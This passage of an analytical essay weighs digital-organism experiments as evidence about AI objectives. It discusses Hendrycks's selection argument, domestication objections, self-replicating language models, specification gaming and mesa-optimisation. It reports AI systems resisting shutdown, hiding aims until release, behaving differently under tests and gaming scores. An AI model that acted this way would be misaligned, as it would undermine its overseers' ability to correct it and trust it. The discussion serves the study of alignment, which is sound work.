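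An experimenter could test self-maintenance by blocking one of the organisation's usual routes for making a function. In the family of functions A(2,1), A(3,2), A(4,3) and so on, A(2,1) makes A(3,2) by acting on itself. If the program cancelled that collision, A(4,3) would still make A(3,2) whenever it acted on another function. This degeneracy would help the organisation last, but the second route was already running before the first was blocked. To count as goal-directed in López-Díaz and Gershenson's sense, the organisation would have to use the second route more because the first had failed, and the increase would have to be larger than the changed numbers of functions would cause by themselves.

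The Avida organisms stopped copying when they received the input numbers used in Ofria's test, so an observer might say that they were hiding from him. An experimenter could check whether they were hiding or following a simple rule about particular numbers by swapping the inputs between the test and the main population. Organisms that were hiding should still stop copying in the test, while organisms that followed the rule would stop in the main population instead. Ofria partly solved his problem by changing the test's inputs, which suggests that the organisms were following a rule.

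Whether a random-code replicator maintains itself depends on whether the system is one tape or the whole kind. If an experimenter corrupted a few essential bytes in one tape and kept all other tapes away from it, it would almost certainly stay broken, because no known replicator checks or restores its own bytes. If the tape were returned to the soup, an intact replicator might overwrite it with a working copy, but the broken tape would not have repaired itself. Under chemical organisation theory, the whole kind could still count as an organisation, because a replicator that meets another tape can produce a second replicator.

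The Ackley–Littman creature can sense its own energy level, so it is the best candidate for Di Paolo's stricter condition. The test is to compare a starving creature with a well-fed one at the same distance from a plant and see whether hunger changes what they do and learn. The evaluation network only adds up weighted inputs, so a step towards the plant should raise the score by the same amount for both. But if the weight on energy is positive, a meal raises the starving creature's score more, because it restores more energy. The creature might therefore learn more from meals when it is hungry, but its evaluations give it no stronger reason to approach food.

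The experimenter could test whether that creature has an objective or only habits by rewiring its controls during its life, so that the action that used to move it north now moves it south. A creature with fixed behaviour would keep choosing the old action and walk away from the plants. If the creature learns from its evaluations, its score would fall at first, and it should gradually switch to an action that raises it. The parasite would fail a similar test, because if hosts changed the label on their copy routines, its calls would stop working for the rest of its life. Only a mutant descendant could find another way to use those routines, as the 51-instruction parasite did against resistant hosts.

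Rewiring would also expose objectives that inborn behaviour had hidden, such as a high score for carnivores. The creatures' instinct to flee would no longer take them to safety, and those that survived long enough to learn would start to approach carnivores. Even then, López-Díaz and Gershenson would probably not call the creatures agents because, although their scores affect what they do, the creatures compare the present only with the moment before.

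## What has been inferred about the objectives of AI systems

Writers on AI have drawn three conclusions from the way selection works. The first is that AI systems will come to preserve themselves without anyone programming them to, because those that don't will disappear. The second is that selecting systems by a measure produces systems that score well on it, whether or not they do what their designers wanted. The third is that training can produce a system whose objective differs from the one its designers trained it on. Digital organisms support these conclusions to very different degrees.

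### Whatever persists

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a detailed version of the argument from persistence:

1. Natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble earlier members and spread at different rates.
2. AI systems will form such a population, because companies and armed forces compete, copy the systems that work best and drop the others.
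3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the conditions that produce altruism among animals are unlikely to hold between AI systems and people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to do so. His examples come mostly from animals and human culture. The lancet liver fluke, for instance, has no intention of harming the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

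Freestone, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that self-perpetuation is the only goal. He reasons that anything that fails to perpetuate itself will vanish before it can pursue other goals, so an AI system that manages someone's diary must first preserve itself. He admits this is tautological.

The principle is a tautology, so it doesn't explain how a thing persists. The primes in the number soup last because nothing happens to them once they have formed. Tierra's parasites spread because they are short and quick to copy. In Avida, an organism's own offspring can land in its cell and kill it without harming the lineage. Lineages in these worlds persist through individuals that do nothing to protect themselves, so Ray's point that Tierra's organisms made their own fitness functions does not show that any of them aims to survive. Hendrycks accepts part of this,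 noting that a selfish agent may give up resources to its offspring or die to save its relatives.

Something like self-preservation appeared in Schmidgall and Hays's video-game networks, which kept the game going by leaving one alien alive. But the researchers had made survival the condition for being copied. For an AI system, the equivalent question is whether resisting shutdown leads to more or fewer copies of the system.

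Hendrycks supports his argument with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × d)/w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has, w is how many copies it leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies, and d is how much its copies differ from it in the trait. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is an average over all individuals.

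Suppose that 50 out of 100 AI systems resist being switched off, and that copies replace the originals in each generation:

| Copies of each resister | Copies of each other system | What developers do to the copies | Resisters in the next generation |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 3 | 1 | Nothing | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | Nothing | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | Remove the trait from two-thirds of the resisters' copies | 25% |

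The equation describes all three cases equally well. It shows that selection can act on AI systems, but the direction of selection depends on who or what determines the number of copies and what happens to them afterwards.

Hendrycks also argues that if AI systems can edit their own code, those that value their own spread above everything else will displace the rest. He calls this "fitness convergence". The reward experiments by Singh and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, because an agent with limited time and a limited learning method did better with a reward that differed from fitness. An agent that could immediately work out the best behaviour would gain nothing from a different reward, so Hendrycks's prediction is more plausible for extremely capable systems than for limited ones.

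Digital organisms therefore support only part of the argument. Traits that nobody asked for can spread among them without a stated objective, but this does not show that a preference for continuing to exist will be one of those traits.

### Gradient descent and domestication

One objection is that developers don't produce AI systems by anything like reproduction. They train a neural network by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. The same network changes throughout, with no offspring or rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but it uses "selection" broadly, to mean any force that shapes a system to fit some demand.

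Hendrycks answers that his argument requires resemblance between generations, not reproduction. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. This is a fair reply, but it means that selection happens through competition between finished models rather than during training, and people decide which of those models to build, sell and withdraw.

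In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object to Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness in AI systems. They accept that AI development may meet his conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Puppies vary, they inherit their parents' traits, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His conditions cover every kind of selection, including breeding, but his prediction of selfishness is based on blind selection in the wild.

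Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are so far domesticated by that standard, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, this could favour the traits he fears.

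Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that developers under pressure from rivals select whatever keeps them competitive rather than what is safest. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer over decades despite commercial and national rivalry. Customers wanted safe flights, and regulators punished failures. They concede that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor, so regulators can't prepare for a short list of known failures, and that even its engineers don't understand its inner workings well. On the second point, they answer that breeders managed for centuries without knowing what genes were, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

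A capable AI system might also work out what its designers want and hide its real aims until they release it. Boudry and Friederich call this argument close to circular, since a system that hides selfish aims must already be selfish. They say the deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

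Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently in the test without any aim to conceal, so hidden behaviour does not have to begin with a selfish motive. But Ofria noticed that replication rates were rising, and he eventually stopped the increase. He decided which mutants to delete, but the organisms reproduced by themselves, which is the kind of incomplete control Boudry and Friederich warn about. The experiment shows how inspection can fail when programs copy themselves, but it is weaker evidence about systems whose developers make every copy.

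### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry revived the question in April 2026 with a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of them work. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people control reproduction, from open "ecosystem" settings, in which they don't. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they also argue that a language model might not have to wait for a lucky mutation. It could predict which abilities it needed to survive and find code that provided them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species.

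Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and that breeder-like control lowers the risk, but they disagree about how close the danger is. Boudry argued in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a commentary for *PNAS* that the team had overstated it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This principle supports acting early, but it isn't evidence that dangerous evolution is any more likely.

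In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) considered the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for a regulator to apply. They proposed assessing whether the whole system around a model, not just the model, has become able to evolve.

### Language models that reproduce

Arend Hintze, who had used grid-walking agents to test definitions of open-endedness, has since studied whether a language model can reproduce and evolve. An AI agent with access to its own files could copy the file that holds its weights. But Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a perfect copy contains no new variation, so a lineage that reproduces only this way cannot evolve. Selection could still favour one existing model over another without changing either lineage.

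Hintze therefore built small models that reproduce less exactly, using a text that serves as both program and data, like von Neumann's tape:

1. The parent model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes out a text, its genome.
2. The surrounding system runs the genome as a program, which builds a new network and trains it to reproduce the same text.
3. The system gives the new network the same prompt, and whatever it writes becomes the next genome. Any slips are mutations.

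The simplest genome was 1,791 bytes long and built a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes in each. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal because it broke the program. He then added about a thousand bytes of comments, text that the computer ignores. A change in one comment did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the mutant inherited it.

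Selection improved these replicators, but also lowered their mutation rates. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so lineages that copy more accurately gain an advantage, even if variation would help them later. Unlike living things, a language model can make its copying perfect, which Hintze suggests may limit its evolution. When he used the weights themselves as the genome, the lineages either broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and stalled.

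Several leading language models could write a working genome when asked, but Hintze considers it currently infeasible, both technically and economically, for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, a small pre-trained model, the offspring copied the genome almost exactly but acquired only part of the parent's knowledge, and the process required billions of words or word fragments of training text and days of processor time. The experiments show that language models can take part in evolution. In the simplest version, training teaches the network only to repeat a text, so its reproduction is no better evidence that it aims to reproduce than a Tierran program's is.

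*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection among AI systems mathematically. It compares aligned AI instances, which spend some of their resources serving people, with self-directed ones, which spend everything on their own replication. In the model, selection can favour a mixture of the two because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone, although in some conditions selection favours no alignment at all. The paper also cites OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026. OpenAI chose the number of agents, so this is still a breeder setting.

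*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that design their successors. The traits of these systems would depend partly on human engineering and partly on how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants. According to the paper, such evolution would differ radically from biological evolution. Boudry and Friederich also expect this, because a system that plans its successor does not select blindly. However, the successor would still reflect the planner's criteria, which might not be what people want.

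### Success on the measure

Selection keeps whatever scores well, but a score seldom captures everything its designer wants. If there is an easier way to score well than doing what the designer wants, selection will tend to favour it once it appears.

Hendrycks illustrates this with an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, expecting this to make it finish quickly. Instead, it kept circling to hit the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but scored higher than boats that followed the course.

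Digital experiments show directly that programs can pass a test without doing the task it was meant to measure. Some AlChemy programs passed a test for addition by always returning the same number, and GenProg's sorting program got a perfect score by returning an empty list. The GenProg result is also evidence against the suggestion that controlling reproduction solves this problem. GenProg made every copy of every candidate, so its programs were completely domesticated, but it could select only for what its tests measured.

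The objection about gradient descent is weak here too. The boat learned from rewards, with no ancestors or offspring, and still made the same kind of mistake. The important factor is that some process favoured high scores, whether or not anything reproduced.

The conclusion has limits. The Avida runs that rewarded only EQU showed that a reward has no effect until something earns it. A good measure can also work as intended. The organisms that did evolve EQU really computed it.

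A system that succeeds on a measure also doesn't necessarily want to succeed on it. The program that returned an empty list had no representation of its score. Hendrycks compares AI systems that behave well only during tests to Volkswagen's cars, which ran differently during emissions tests. Volkswagen designed its software to cheat, but selection can produce the same pattern without anyone planning it.

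### Mesa-optimisation

The argument about inner objectives comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because a person did the searching when designing its shape.

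Gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that score well by the designers' criterion, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The network it produces might be an optimiser too, for example if it compares several plans before acting. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective. The argument runs:

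1. Training keeps changes that improve performance on the base objective.
2. One way for a network to perform well is to contain an optimiser.
3. Several different inner objectives can lead to equally good performance in training.
4. Training may therefore produce a system whose inner objective differs from the base objective, and the difference may only become visible in new conditions.

Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red:

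| What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---:|---:|
| A red door, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door, later | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that isn't a door, later | 0 | 1 |

Nothing in training distinguishes the two objectives. An agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully go to the wrong place if the doors were blue. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment. In their terms, inner alignment means matching the inner objective to the base objective, and outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the designers want. The boat race was a failure of outer alignment, because the score itself was the wrong objective.

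"Risks from Learned Optimization" claims only that training can produce a system with an inner objective that differs from the one it was trained on, and describes the conditions under which this happens as very poorly understood. Hendrycks considers this possibility a fragile basis for worrying about AI because it depends on a particular flaw in training, whereas competition would act on AI systems whatever happened inside them. But his argument predicts selfish behaviour with or without an inner objective, so the two arguments explain different things.

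The digital organism closest to a mesa-optimiser is the Ackley–Littman creature. It adjusts its action weights to raise a score calculated by its evaluation network, which arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since they count learning algorithms as optimisers. Shielding let some of its evolved evaluations drift away from anything useful for survival, which is good evidence for the claim that a mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from what selection favours. It is not evidence that selection builds optimisers, because Ackley and Littman designed the evaluation network and the learning rule themselves.

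Networked Tierra is also limited as evidence of evolved objectives, because Ray's team wrote the rule its organisms used to choose computers. Associative learning in Avida evolved without a component designed for it, but it may be only a fixed procedure. None of these systems clearly evolved both a search process and a separate objective to guide it.

### The human case

Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution as an example of selection producing an optimiser whose aims differ from what it was selected for. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Plants do this with fixed responses, but humans make plans, and few people plan to spread their genes. Many use contraception or decide not to have children. Evolution would then be the base optimiser and the human brain a mesa-optimiser. In a footnote, they call this "an evocative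 analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny, and to some extent a proof that such an optimiser can exist.

Other writers have relied more heavily on the human case, as a reason to expect that training won't give AI systems the objectives people want. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that it supports the opposite conclusion. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape if evolutionary success is measured by the number of copies of a species' genes. If intelligent species usually stopped breeding, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier ones, and nobody has found any. He adds that some people consciously want many descendants, and that their genes would spread if other motives for reproducing failed.

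Commenters replied that evolution favours genes that increase their share of the population, rather than maximising the number of genes. One described a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but which makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. That gene will spread until everyone has it, even if the species dies out. By this standard, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are working against what selection favours. Another commenter objected that the standard would count a gene as successful if it took over a population while cutting it from a million to ten. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species.

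The two sides disagree partly because Cannell's figures measure how the species has done so far, while the commenters are asking what human brains aim at. A brain could score well by evolution's measure for a long time and still aim at something else, just as the agent that seeks red doors scores well until someone paints them blue. The absence of ruins that Cannell cites is also weak evidence, because very few lineages are known to have come anywhere near human intelligence.

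Another reply is that fitness was never evolution's target in the way that a score is the target of training. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. When soot darkened English trees, selection favoured dark moths, and when the air cleared, it favoured pale ones again. Selection gave people a desire for sex, a wish for children and an urge to care for them, and most people still have all three. On this view, training that rewards the same thing throughout should be more reliable than evolution. But constant training doesn't help if two objectives always coincide during it, as they did in the mazes with red doors.

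Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain and its rewards, and the brain then learns most of what it knows during one lifetime. Gradient descent changes a network's weights directly, thousands of times or more, so it may resemble an animal's learning more than its evolution. The Ackley–Littman creature has both inherited weights that judge outcomes and learned weights that choose actions. If AI training is more like learning, the way human aims departed from genetic fitness is poor evidence about the aims that training produces.

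That objection weakens the analogy more than it weakens Hubinger and colleagues' argument, which applies to any process that keeps whatever performs well, including gradient descent. Without the analogy, though, the argument needs evidence from trained networks. Digital organisms can't yet replace the human case, since researchers built the clearest inner optimisers in them by hand. The human case is one example from a process that differs from training in several ways, and it doesn't show how often training would produce the same result.
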